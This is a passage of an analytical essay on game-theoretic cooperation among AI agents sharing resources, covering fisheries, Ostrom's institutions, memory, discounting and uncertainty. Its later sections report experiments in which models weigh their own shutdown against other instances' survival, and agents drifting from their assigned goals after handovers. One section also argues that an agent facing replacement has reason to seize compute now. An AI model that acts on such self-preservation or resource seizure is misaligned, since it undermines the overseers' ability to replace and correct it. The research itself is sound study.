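| 0.9 | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 33% | 16% |

More patient users leave more fish, but five separate users with δ = 0.99 still leave less than joint managers with δ = 0.5.

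*Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) helps explain why. Each country catches more when the stock is larger, so if one country leaves an extra ton in the sea, the other takes about 35 percent of whatever that ton adds to the next stock. The country that conserves therefore loses part of the benefit to the other.

Amir and Nannerup then suppose that each country commits at the outset to a fixed list of future catches, in tons, and never looks at the stock again. An extra ton left in the sea no longer raises the other country's catch, and the outcome is exactly the same as under joint management. Neither country could gain by breaking its plan if the other kept to its own. The countries therefore do better when they observe nothing than when they observe only the stock. A regulator could try to use this result by collecting binding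 plans in advance, and the software equivalent might be reserving compute a month ahead. The result is fragile because it assumes that the stock grows without randomness and that catches don't affect prices.

Under Levhari and Mirman's growth rule, overfishing shrinks the stock but never destroys it. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that grows by a constant percentage. With δ = 0.9, joint managers leave 90 percent of the stock each round, while two separate users leave about 82 percent. If the remaining fish increase by 15 percent a round, the stock grows by 3.5 percent a round under joint management and shrinks by 6 percent under separate use, eventually to nothing.

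The countries in the fish war overfish however patient they are, even though they meet in every round and depend on the same stock. Repetition, a shared resource and long-lived goals therefore do not guarantee cooperation. Each country responds only to the number of fish, not to how the other behaved, so neither is rewarded for restraint or punished for overfishing. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) shows that more restrained equilibria are possible when the same countries remember past catches.

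### Hardin and Ostrom

The best-known account of overuse is much simpler than the fish war. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly its whole value, about +1, while all the herdsmen share the cost of the overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concludes that they are all heading for ruin.

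By this calculation the herdsmen will keep too many cattle, but they won't necessarily ruin the pasture. As grass gets scarcer, an extra animal is worth less and a herdsman with a large herd loses more from overgrazing, so he may stop adding animals well before the grass is gone. The fish war ends in overuse without ruin under one growth rule and in ruin under the other, so how bad the tragedy gets depends on the biology as well as the incentives.

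Ostrom's research challenged the assumption that users can't change their situation. Her team assembled case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems around the world. Of 44 groups of coastal fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organization. In Nepal, irrigation systems that farmers governed themselves generally delivered water more fairly, stayed in better repair and grew more rice than those the government ran.

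Ostrom drew eight design principles from the systems that had lasted longest. They include clear boundaries around the resource and its users, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated violations. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 studies that bear on the principles and found strong support for them. Ostrom's team found no group that used grim trigger, a strategy in which a single violation, even an accidental one, ends cooperation permanently.

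Laboratory experiments help identify what the users contribute. Groups of eight people divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a common pool whose return fell with overuse. A group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens in the pool. Self-interested players would be expected to put in 64 between them, and groups that couldn't talk put in even more. Talking face to face raised earnings considerably, even though promises weren't enforced. When people could fine each other but not talk, they used fines so heavily that the cost cancelled much of the benefit. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the maximum.

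Hardin and Ostrom disagree less than their reputations suggest. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which fairly describes fishers who fine one another under rules they wrote themselves. In his later Econlib entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he limited his prediction of ruin to an "unmanaged commons". Ostrom found that isolated and anonymous people do overharvest. They differ mainly over how often users can organize management for themselves. The field evidence favours Ostrom, but it doesn't show that users usually succeed, because many groups have failed.

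For AI agents, the evidence suggests that sharing a resource matters much less than whether they can talk, monitor each other and make rules. Whether they can do so depends on how people deploy them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent, systems in which several organizations agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organization can impose quotas. Agents from many organizations on the open internet are closer to Hardin's herdsmen, unless they or their owners build something like Ostrom's institutions.

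### Programs that steal the energy they need

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a shared resource could produce restraint among agents that can't remember, talk or punish. Its simulation contains 16,384 programs, each consisting of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor. Every round, the simulation gives each program 24 units of energy and pairs it with another at random. It joins the two into one loop of memory that both can read and overwrite, lets them run, and splits them again.

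Each instruction uses one unit of energy, and the program with more energy is more likely to run the next instruction. There is no copy command, so a program reproduces only if its code happens to write itself over its partner. Programs that could do this emerged from the random bytes.

One instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner but wastes 20 percent of it. If it takes 16 units, the thief gains 12.8. A program that refrains therefore gives up 12.8 units and saves its partner 16, which makes this a donation game with b = 16 and c = 12.8. In a fixed pair with memory, grim trigger could sustain cooperation only if δ were above 0.8. These programs have neither memory nor fixed partners, so the standard theory predicts that stealing will spread. But in the main experiments, stealing fell to low levels at every theft size Jha and colleagues tried.

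Their explanation is that stealing uses up the energy that copying needs. An efficient program can copy itself in 11 steps, and a pair receives 48 units of fresh energy. A program that steals 17 units at every step wastes so much that the pair runs out before the copy is complete, leaving only scrambled code. Programs that don't steal can save energy from round to round, which makes them faster. They also sometimes overwrite a program while it is still stealing.

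The evidence supports this explanation only in part. When Jha and colleagues turned off mutation and introduced a few thieves, stealing dropped sharply as the size of each theft rose from 16 to 32 units, as the explanation predicts. In a broader set of runs, the share of thieves fell and then rose again, averaging 31 percent of the population when each theft took 16 units, 8 percent at 24, 23 percent at 32 and 30 percent at 64. The amount wasted made almost no difference, with thieves making up about 20 percent of the population whether they kept 25 or 95 percent of what they took. If waste alone limited their numbers, thieves should have been much more common when they kept nearly everything.

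In a simpler simulation, the order of events determines which strategy takes over. Each of 1,000 agents always cooperates or always defects, mutual defection drains energy, and an agent with more energy is more likely to replace its partner with a copy of itself. If copying depends on energy levels after the encounter, defectors take over because they can use what they have just gained. With the same payoffs and waste, cooperators take over if copying depends on energy levels before the encounter.

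Cooperators also win if copying happens before the encounter, but then every agent plays against a copy of itself, which looks more like the copy-matching programs in the first section than cooperation between strangers. When agents could inherit different timings, cooperators took over if mutual defection drained energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share even where mutual defection added energy.

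The result also has exceptions. When some locations received much more energy than others, populations with random partners collapsed into simple, low-energy programs, and only populations whose programs met their immediate neighbours did well. In another variant, programs could also give energy away, and they received no free energy once they held more than 128 units. Stealing then spread through much of the population under one of the rules for deducting energy for instructions.

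The simulation has serious limits as a model of AI agents. "Cooperation" means only not stealing, and the successful cooperators still reproduce by erasing other programs. Every program can rewrite its partner's code, whereas most real systems restrict access to an agent's internals. Stealing becomes rare because programs that steal leave fewer copies, not because programs foresee the consequences and choose restraint.

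Deployed AI agents may not face that kind of selection. If an agent exhausts a shared compute budget, its owner can restart it unchanged. Its behaviour will change only if someone responds to the loss by retraining, reconfiguring or replacing it, and an owner whose own work was finished before the budget ran out has little reason to do that.

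## Long-lived goals and the weight of the future

Restraint benefits an agent only if later rounds matter to it. So far the discount factor, δ, has represented how much they matter, but it combines several facts about an agent, some of which are much less stable for software than for people.

### What goes into the discount factor

Suppose an agent buys server time for its owner from the same supplier every ten weeks, and each deal works like a round of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Besides patience and the chance of another deal, the two parts of δ introduced earlier, the weight of the next deal depends on the chance that the agent will still have the same goal when it takes place. If the owner has moved it to a different job by then, cheap server time is worth nothing to it. Provided these chances are independent,

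δ = patience × chance of meeting again × chance that the goal survives.

With values of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5, δ is about 0.45. This is above the threshold of 1/3 for grim trigger, under which one defection ends cooperation permanently. Against a supplier using grim trigger, cooperating is worth about 3.6 in total and defecting 3. But δ is below the threshold of 1/2 for win-stay, lose-shift, which resumes cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Against a supplier using that strategy, defecting earns 3 over two rounds and cooperating about 2.9. The agent would therefore defect against this supplier, but cooperate with one using grim trigger.

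If deals are ten weeks apart, a 50 percent chance of the agent losing its goal between them amounts to a chance of about 1 percent per day. Making the agent perfectly patient would raise δ only from 0.446 to 0.45. If its goal had a 90 percent chance of surviving from one deal to the next, δ would be 0.8.

If the supplier's goal is as fragile as the agent's, and a supplier with a new goal stops cooperating, the agent has to multiply by 0.5 again. The product falls to about 0.22, which is too low to sustain cooperation even with grim trigger.

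Experiments with people reveal little about how long-lived goals affect cooperation. Dal Bó varied the chance of another round, but his participants' goals presumably stayed the same throughout a session.

### When the partner forgets

Deterrence also requires an agent's partner to remember what the agent did. If the partner will have lost that record by the next round, the agent may have no reason to cooperate, even if it cares a great deal about that round.

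Suppose the partner uses grim trigger, but its record of a defection survives from each round to the next only with probability m. Once the record is gone, both players go back to cooperating. Defecting gains c today and costs b − c in every later round in which the record still exists. Cooperating is therefore better when

(b − c)(δm + (δm)² + …) > c, which simplifies to δm > c/b.

This condition is the same as the earlier one for reputations, except that the chance that a record survives replaces the chance that a new partner sees it. For the purchasing agent, with δ at 0.45, the record has to survive each round about 75 percent of the time. If the partner always forgets, the condition can't be met, however patient the agent is.

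A language-model agent's working memory is its context, the text that the model can read when it chooses an action. Operators often clear or summarise the context when it fills up or a session ends. The agent's goal usually survives such a reset because it is part of the standing instructions, so the agent still has the same reasons to look ahead. But other agents can cheat it more easily, because it no longer knows who cheated it before.

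*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of memory while holding the prospect of future rounds fixed. Copies of seven openly available models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The prompt stated a 99 percent chance of another round and instructed the agents to maximise their long-term reward. Agents that could see no earlier rounds mostly defected, and in two games they hardly cooperated at all. Letting them see the last two rounds sharply increased cooperation in most models.

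### Budgets, replacements and handovers

Many agents work within a fixed budget of steps or tokens. If an agent cares only about its current task, the end of the budget is a known last round, and cooperation can unravel as it does in any game of known length. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes agents that kept a simulated fishery full for most of a 120-round game and then emptied it in the final rounds. This was the best strategy because their goal ended with the game, so leftover fish had no value. Agents fishing for an owner who also wanted fish next year would have had reason to leave some, even if the owner planned to use different agents then.

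When an owner replaces the model behind an agent, the new model may inherit the old one's instructions and files, but it is less certain to inherit the goal. An early study of this problem, *Technical Report* (2025), found that every agent it tested tended to drift from its goal when it had to adapt over long periods under pressure to do something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models in a stock-trading simulation. The agents had to maximise profit while messages and news urged them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the goal.

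Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. The instructions were still to pursue profit, but several models continued the drift they found in the record. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the written goal partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, apparently because their own earlier actions outweighed the new instructions. Current models may do better, since all of these are at least a year old. But the results show that passing on memory can change a goal as well as preserve it. *Artificial Id* similarly warns that corrupted state and unintended behaviour can persist from one task to the next.

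A simple simulation in the same paper shows that steady pursuit of something doesn't require a lasting individual. Tiny controllers take turns steering one body around a dish. Each controller has a clock that runs twenty times more slowly near food, and when the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. No controller lasts long or has a stated goal, yet in a version where the food moved, the share of time spent near it rose from about 3 percent to between 68 and 86 percent. The simulation has no dilemma in it, so it isn't evidence about cooperation.

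Cooperation doesn't seem to require the same agent to stay in place. A shop can keep a good reputation after all its staff have changed. Whether an agent about to be replaced has reason to cooperate depends on whether it gives weight to its successor's payoffs and whether its partner will treat the successor according to the agent's record. If a supplier starts a new file for every new model, the outgoing model can cheat in its last week without exposing its owner to retaliation. If the supplier keeps the old file but the outgoing model doesn't care what happens after it is gone, the threat of retaliation won't deter it.

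### Which successors an agent cares about

Copying makes this harder, because an agent may have several successors that are equally like it. Perrault and Wilder's simulated economy shows how three models from 2026 deal with this problem. Each running copy of a model, or instance, pays 10 credits in upkeep after every round and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below 0. A model chooses between two task packages, each with one payment for itself and another for a second instance.

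In one version, the model has 9 credits and the other instance has 20. The model can take 1 credit, which is just enough to keep it running, or get nothing and shut down while the other instance gets 10,000. In a second version, the positions are reversed, and the model can collect 100 credits if it lets the other instance shut down. A third version involves no threat of shutdown and measures how many credits for itself the model treats as equal to 40 for the other instance. Perrault and Wilder repeated these choices with different descriptions of the other instance, including the model's own continuation, a fork of it, and models with different weights.

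As the first section described, GPT Sol 5.6 would usually accept shutdown for its "continuation" but almost never for its "fork". When nobody's survival was at stake, the model valued a credit for either one as highly as a credit for itself. It valued credits for an unrelated model with similar goals just as highly, but gave less weight to credits for other partners. This suggests that it might care about a successor under either name in everyday dealings.

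GPT Sol 5.6 also often let its own continuation shut down when that earned it 100 credits. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it acted as if it were maximizing the combined total for itself and its continuation, regardless of which one survived.

GLM 5.3 behaved much like GPT Sol 5.6, although it put some value on keeping any partner running. Claude Fable 5.1 usually accepted its own shutdown to keep almost any partner running. The main exception was a partner that spent its spare credits on video games, and Claude was more willing to let that partner shut down.

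These attitudes depended heavily on the setting. In one condition, the prompt described the economy as part of training and defined each model's reward as the number of credits it accumulated, averaged over many runs. GPT Sol 5.6 then stopped giving weight to credits for its fork and valued only those for its continuation or for a model with similar goals. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, began to favour its continuation and fork over other models. Perrault and Wilder see this as a sensible strategy for an agent that expects its copies to choose as it does.

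Each response was a single choice in the first round, and no later rounds took place. The experiment therefore measures how much weight models say they would give to a successor, which is one component of δ, but not whether they sustain cooperation. GLM 5.3 called the situation a test or simulation in 19 percent of its responses in the ordinary setting. Motives can be hard to identify even outside a test. Perrault and Wilder point out that the OpenAI agents that seemed to sacrifice their own success for the group in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident could have valued the group itself or simply shared its goals.

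### Agents that pay to think

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents use energy in every round to stay active. Five agents, each running a different small model, share a pool of 12 jobs a day for 30 days. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. Agents lose energy for every token they generate, and larger models lose more per token. An agent with no energy left stops running until another agent donates some.

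Each morning the agents recommend actions to one another, then each decides alone whether to attempt a job, donate or do nothing. They can see their own last 10 rounds and the others' last five. The prompt gives each agent the goal of maximising its own energy in the competitive setting and the group's total energy in the cooperative setting. Hansen and colleagues ran each setting five times.

| Model | Days active, competitive | Days active, cooperative | Share of actions spent donating, cooperative |
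|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No agent donated in the competitive setting. With the group goal, the smaller agents gave away energy to revive the two larger ones, and some ran out themselves. The five agents were active for a combined 112 days per run, compared with 109 in the competitive setting, so the donations mostly moved activity from one agent to another. The two larger agents earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units for every unit they spent, so many of these donations probably left the group with less energy. If so, they don't count as cooperation in the sense used here.

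Removing all memory made the agents more reckless. The share of attempts that went to hard jobs rose from 38 to 57 percent in the competitive setting and from 36 to 58 percent in the cooperative one, and survival became less predictable. But agents with the group goal still donated. The prompt restated that goal every day, so they could help others without remembering who had helped them. Reciprocity would have required memory, but even the competitive agents with memory never developed reciprocity. This is weak evidence against reciprocity, because an agent that revived a rival had to compete with it for the same jobs.

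Without the morning discussion, agents attempted fewer hard jobs and survived longer, since talking uses energy. They also picked the same job more often, with these collisions rising from about 13 to 21 per run in the competitive setting and from 9 to 21 in the cooperative one. Hansen and colleagues take this as evidence that discussion helps agents coordinate. But some of the increase must come from more agents being alive to collide. In another variant, which charged every model the same rate per token, all five agents survived and held discussions every day, and they still had 19 or 20 collisions per run.

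The experiment varies whose energy the goal covers, but not how long the goal lasts. It shows that a group goal can lead small models to make sacrifices to help each other when they have no record of past help, but not whether a longer-lived selfish goal would do the same.

### When a longer future leads to conflict

An agent that seizes lasting control of a resource benefits in every later round. If the resource yields 1 unit per round, control is worth 1/(1 − δ) units, where δ is the discount factor. That is 2 units at δ = 0.5 and 10 at δ = 0.9. A patient agent may therefore have more reason to fight for sole control of a lake than to share it.

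*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) studied a case in which one side is about to become stronger. In each round, player A proposes how to divide a resource worth 1. Player B can accept or fight. Fighting costs each of them 0.2, and the winner keeps the whole resource from then on. B has a 70 percent chance of winning in the first round but only 30 percent in any later round.

Suppose δ = 0.7. The resource is worth about 3.3 in total, so fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 3.3 − 0.2, or about 2.1, to B. Even if A offers B everything in the first round, B can expect no more than its fighting value afterwards, so accepting is worth only about 1.6. B therefore rejects any offer. A would like to promise generous terms later, but B has no reason to believe that A will keep the promise once A is stronger. At δ = 0.3, fighting is worth 0.8 and a large enough offer is worth more, so the two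 can settle.

Tingley had 72 students play this game for money. Once they had experience, they rejected 63 percent of first-round offers when the chance of another round was 0.7 and 51 percent when it was 0.3. The difference is in the predicted direction but statistically weak (p = 0.08). It was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, where the rejection rates were 61 and 45 percent. The theory predicts no fighting in the short game, so many of the students must have had other reasons to fight.

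Related models reach the same conclusion without a predetermined shift in power. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that war becomes more likely as the future matters more, because a victory today can bring a growing advantage later. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996), waste also increases with the growth rate of resources and the effectiveness of fighting. Computing capacity could be such a resource if the agent that controls it can use it to gain more. An agent that expects a better model to compete with it next month would then be in B's position, with a reason to take what it can now.

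### Feuds and extortion

Long memories can also prolong conflict after a mistake, because one defection leads to another and both stay visible for many rounds. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, cooperation was usually highest when agents could see five or fewer earlier rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it saw the last 2 rounds and in 21 percent when it saw the last 80.

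To check whether long prompts were just confusing the models, Liu and colleagues kept the length the same but replaced the real history with an invented one full of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the record was at least partly responsible for the earlier drop. They also trained one model on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points, depending on the game. This may not show that looking ahead ends feuds, because 98 percent of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice and the model could have simply learned to cooperate. Still, under the condition δm > c/b, a patient agent can sustain cooperation with a partner whose memory fades. At δ = 0.9, a record with a 50 percent chance of lasting from one round to the next is enough to deter defection, and the punishment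 for an accident lasts only one round on average.

Even when patience sustains cooperation, one side may take most of the gains. Suppose players X and Y play the donation game, and X defects in the first round and then copies Y's previous move. Y loses 1 each time it cooperates but gains 3 in the next round, when X copies the move. As long as δ is above 1/3, Y does best to cooperate in every round, including the first. At δ = 5/7, X then earns 8 in total and Y earns 4.

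X's strategy is an example of extortion, and it guarantees X twice Y's payoff whatever Y does. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, work out when a player can enforce a fixed ratio like this. In the donation game, the smallest δ that allows a ratio of χ to 1 is

δ = (χc + b)/(χb + c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, an extortioner needs a δ of at least 5/7 to enforce a ratio of 2 to 1, but only 1/2 to enforce 5 to 1. As δ falls towards 1/3, the extortioner can enforce a ratio only by taking nearly everything. Below 1/3, no extortion strategy exists, for the same reason that grim trigger can't sustain cooperation there.

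Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, find similar thresholds in larger groups, where group size also limits what one player can enforce. An extortioner never cooperates first, so two extortioners who meet will defect forever and earn nothing. Ichinose and Masuda also show that generous strategies, which let the other player come out ahead when cooperation falls short, become possible above the same threshold of 1/3. A long-lived goal therefore makes both extortion and generosity available to an agent, but patience alone doesn't determine which it will use.

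## What uncertainty about the environment does

Most of the calculations so far assume that agents see each other's moves and know how their resource behaves. Agents that share a lake may be unsure about both. An agent may not know whether a neighbour caused a poor catch, how many fish are left, how well they will breed next month or how far the stock can fall before it collapses. It may not even know whether the agents' interests conflict, since fish could be so plentiful that nobody's catch affects anyone else.

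Researchers classify uncertainty in different ways. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, separate uncertainty about what will happen, what the current state is and what others will do. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, distinguish environmental uncertainty from social uncertainty, or uncertainty about how other agents will behave. These distinctions matter because the effect on cooperation depends on what the agents don't know.

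### Accidental defections

Suppose each player in the donation game does the opposite of what it intended with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one player errs in a given round is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the first error comes after about ten rounds on average. If both play grim trigger, cooperation then ends for good, although neither intended to defect.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, two players using grim trigger can expect to earn about 10.6 each in total, compared with 20 if nobody made mistakes. Players using win-stay, lose-shift usually return to cooperation one round after an error, and they can expect about 17.5. But errors also make this strategy harder to sustain. If e is the error rate, the condition for cooperating becomes

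δ > c/((b − c)(1 − 2e)²),

which raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.62. The extra term appears because errors loosen the link between defection and punishment. Without errors, choosing to defect raises the chance of punishment from 0 to 100 percent. With them, it raises the chance from 9.5 to 90.5 percent.

Players can also avoid feuds by being slower to punish. Under tit-for-two-tats, a player defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. With an error rate of 5 percent, a cooperative partner has a 1 in 400 chance of defecting by mistake in both of two given rounds. But a partner can defect in every second round without ever being punished, and so earn 2.5 per round instead of 2.

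### Punishing bad luck

In many settings, agents see only a result that depends partly on chance. Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) considers firms that have agreed to limit their output but observe only the market price. A low price could mean that one of them secretly sold too much or that demand was weak. In the paper's equilibrium, whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms compete for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to limiting output.

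The same idea works in the donation game. Suppose the benefit of 3 and the cost of 1 are only averages, and payoffs vary too much to reveal the other player's move, but both players see whether each round was good or bad overall. A round has a 10 percent chance of being bad if both cooperate and a 60 percent chance if one defects. At δ = 0.9, one round of mutual defection after each bad round isn't enough to deter cheating, because a cheat gains 1 and has an expected loss of only about 0.8. Two rounds are enough, because they raise the expected loss to about 1.5. Each player's expected total is then about 17.1, compared with 10.5 if a bad round ended cooperation forever.

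Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every punishment is a response to bad luck. The players know this, but they have to punish anyway, because cheating would have no downside if they didn't. Someone studying a group of AI agents could therefore see cooperation break down from time to time and wrongly conclude that one of them had defected.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed in 1994 that a version of the folk theorem holds for noisy games like this, provided everyone sees the same signal and it is informative enough about who did what. If each agent sees only a private signal, one may start punishing while the others see no reason to.

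### How people respond to noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how 384 people handle accidental defections. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, and in the main conditions a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players were told when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. At that rate the first error comes after about four rounds, roughly halfway through an average game.

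People cooperated 32 percent of the time when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, a ratio at which constant defection was the only equilibrium. They cooperated between 49 and 61 percent of the time at ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, where cooperation could be an equilibrium. Risk dominance, which predicts behaviour well in games without errors, predicted it less well here. It implied a large rise in cooperation between ratios of 2 and 2.5, but the largest rise came between 1.5 and 2.

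A low error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation. At a ratio of 4, cooperation was 78 percent without errors, 82 percent with an error rate of 1/16 and 59 percent with a rate of 1/8.

People adapted mainly by tolerating a partner's first defection, since it might have been an error. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before punishing, and these lenient strategies were among the successful ones. Few people used tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. A separate measure of generosity did little to explain who was lenient, so Fudenberg and colleagues think the motive was mostly strategic.

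The *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* page in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat this study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

Leniency also appears in theory about cooperation between strangers. Heller and Mohlin study players who see a few of a new partner's past actions, in games where defecting is more tempting against a defector than against a cooperator. In the arrangement that sustains cooperation, everyone cooperates with a partner who shows no defections and defects against one who shows two or more, but only some players punish a single defection.

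### Judging a partner by results

An agent that can't see its partner's actions can still look at its own rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, propose that an agent cooperate as long as its average reward so far stays above a threshold T, and act selfishly otherwise. They set the threshold at

T = (1 − α) × (reward when both cooperate) + α × (reward when cooperating with a defector),

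where α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how lenient the agent is. In the donation game, T = 2(1 − α) − α = 2 − 3α. A partner that defects in a share x of the rounds reduces a cooperating agent's average to 2 − 3x, so the agent tolerates defection in up to a share α of the rounds. With α = 0.1, a careful partner could defect in almost one round in ten and earn about 2.1 per round.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, over a long enough game, a partner that always cooperates reaches full mutual cooperation with the agent. A partner that keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold T earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The partner can also do what Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize", which means restoring cooperation by giving the agent extra reward.

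The proof assumes that long-run average rewards don't depend on where the game started. This assumption fails for a lake whose fish stock can permanently collapse, because later cooperation can't bring the fish back. The rule is therefore better suited to resources that recover than to those that can be lost.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the rule in a simulated fishery where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across. Fish appear young and mature as they swim to the other side. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so an agent that leaves a young fish gives up 1 and lets the other agent gain 3, as when cooperating in the donation game used so far. Agents following the rule cooperated with cooperators and with one another, and they soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

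The rule failed when rewards were very noisy. In a version of the video game Pong, an agent that scored gained 1 point and its opponent lost 2. Agents following the rule did well until Peysakhovich and Lerer replaced the 2-point loss with a 10 percent chance of losing 20 points, which is the same loss on average. In games of 1,000 steps, defecting against these agents earned more than cooperating with them, because the agents often took too long to notice the harm. A more demanding strategy, which estimated the expected effect of each of the partner's actions, still made cooperation the better choice, but an agent can use it only if it can see what its partner does.

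### When agents can't see the resource clearly

Agents may also not know the state of the resource itself. Kleshnina and colleagues' simulations showed that this can raise or lower cooperation. Barfuss and Mann examined a simpler case, in which a single learning agent harvests a renewable stock and can't tell some neighbouring stock levels apart. In most cases this lowered the agent's reward, but in a few it raised the reward by about 1 percent and made learning about 10 percent faster.

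A fully rational agent can't gain from a less precise view of its environment, so the small benefit came from how the agent learned. The imprecise views that helped led it to harvest as if it were more patient than its discount factor implied.

In another of their tasks, an agent had to find its way through a grid while sensing only whether there were walls to its left and right. It did better with δ = 0.4 and more exploration than with δ = 0.99 and less exploration, while the reverse was true for an agent that could see its exact position. Remembering one previous action or observation halved the gap in reward between the two agents. Neither task involves a second agent, so the results aren't direct evidence about cooperation. But they suggest that environmental uncertainty and long-lived goals can work against each other, since planning far ahead is less useful to an agent that doesn't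 know where it is.

### A collapse point that nobody knows

Some resources recover from moderate overuse but collapse beyond a critical point. If the agents know where that point is, the dilemma can disappear. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that the threat of collapse then enforces the agreement, because an agent whose extra use would trigger the collapse loses far more than it gains.

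Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

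Suppose nine students contribute 15 chips each. The tenth can bring the total to 150 by contributing 15 chips, which costs €6. Contributing nothing would save the €6 but forfeit €0.75 in payments from the pool and cause the €15 loss. Nobody gains by defecting if the others do their part, so the game is now a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma. If nobody else contributes, a student with 20 chips can't reach 150 and also does best to contribute nothing.

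Now suppose the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200 chips, all equally likely. The group would do best to contribute all 200. But each chip beyond the first 100 reduces the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it. With the €0.05 payment, that student gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. Everyone therefore prefers to leave the expensive chips to others. Without them the group can't get past 100, so the cheap chips can't prevent the loss, and each returns its buyer only €0.05 of the €0.10 it costs.

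| What the students faced | Average target proposed | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss of €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold severely damaged cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did not. Students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, but contributed about half as much. Roughly four in five of them gave less than they had pledged, compared with one in fifty of those who knew the threshold. They still contributed more than the zero that theory predicts for self-interested players, mostly by buying cheap chips.

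How precisely does a group need to know the threshold? Suppose everyone else contributes enough to be safe. A student who drops one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost €0.05 payment. If the threshold lies within a range w chips wide, dropping the chip adds 1/w to the chance of losing €15. Contributing is therefore worthwhile when

15/w > 0.95, which simplifies to w < 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this line. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When it was between 140 and 160, no group avoided the loss. Better information may therefore have very little effect on behaviour until it is precise enough, and then change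 it abruptly.

Later experiments have supported the main finding. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), groups coordinate well when the threshold is known and fail when it is uncertain. But they cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so the fear of a possible collapse still encourages some cooperation.

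Software has an advantage here because people build many of its thresholds. An operator that knows its server fails above 1,000 requests a second can tell every agent that uses the server, but nobody can tell fishers the point at which a fishery will collapse.

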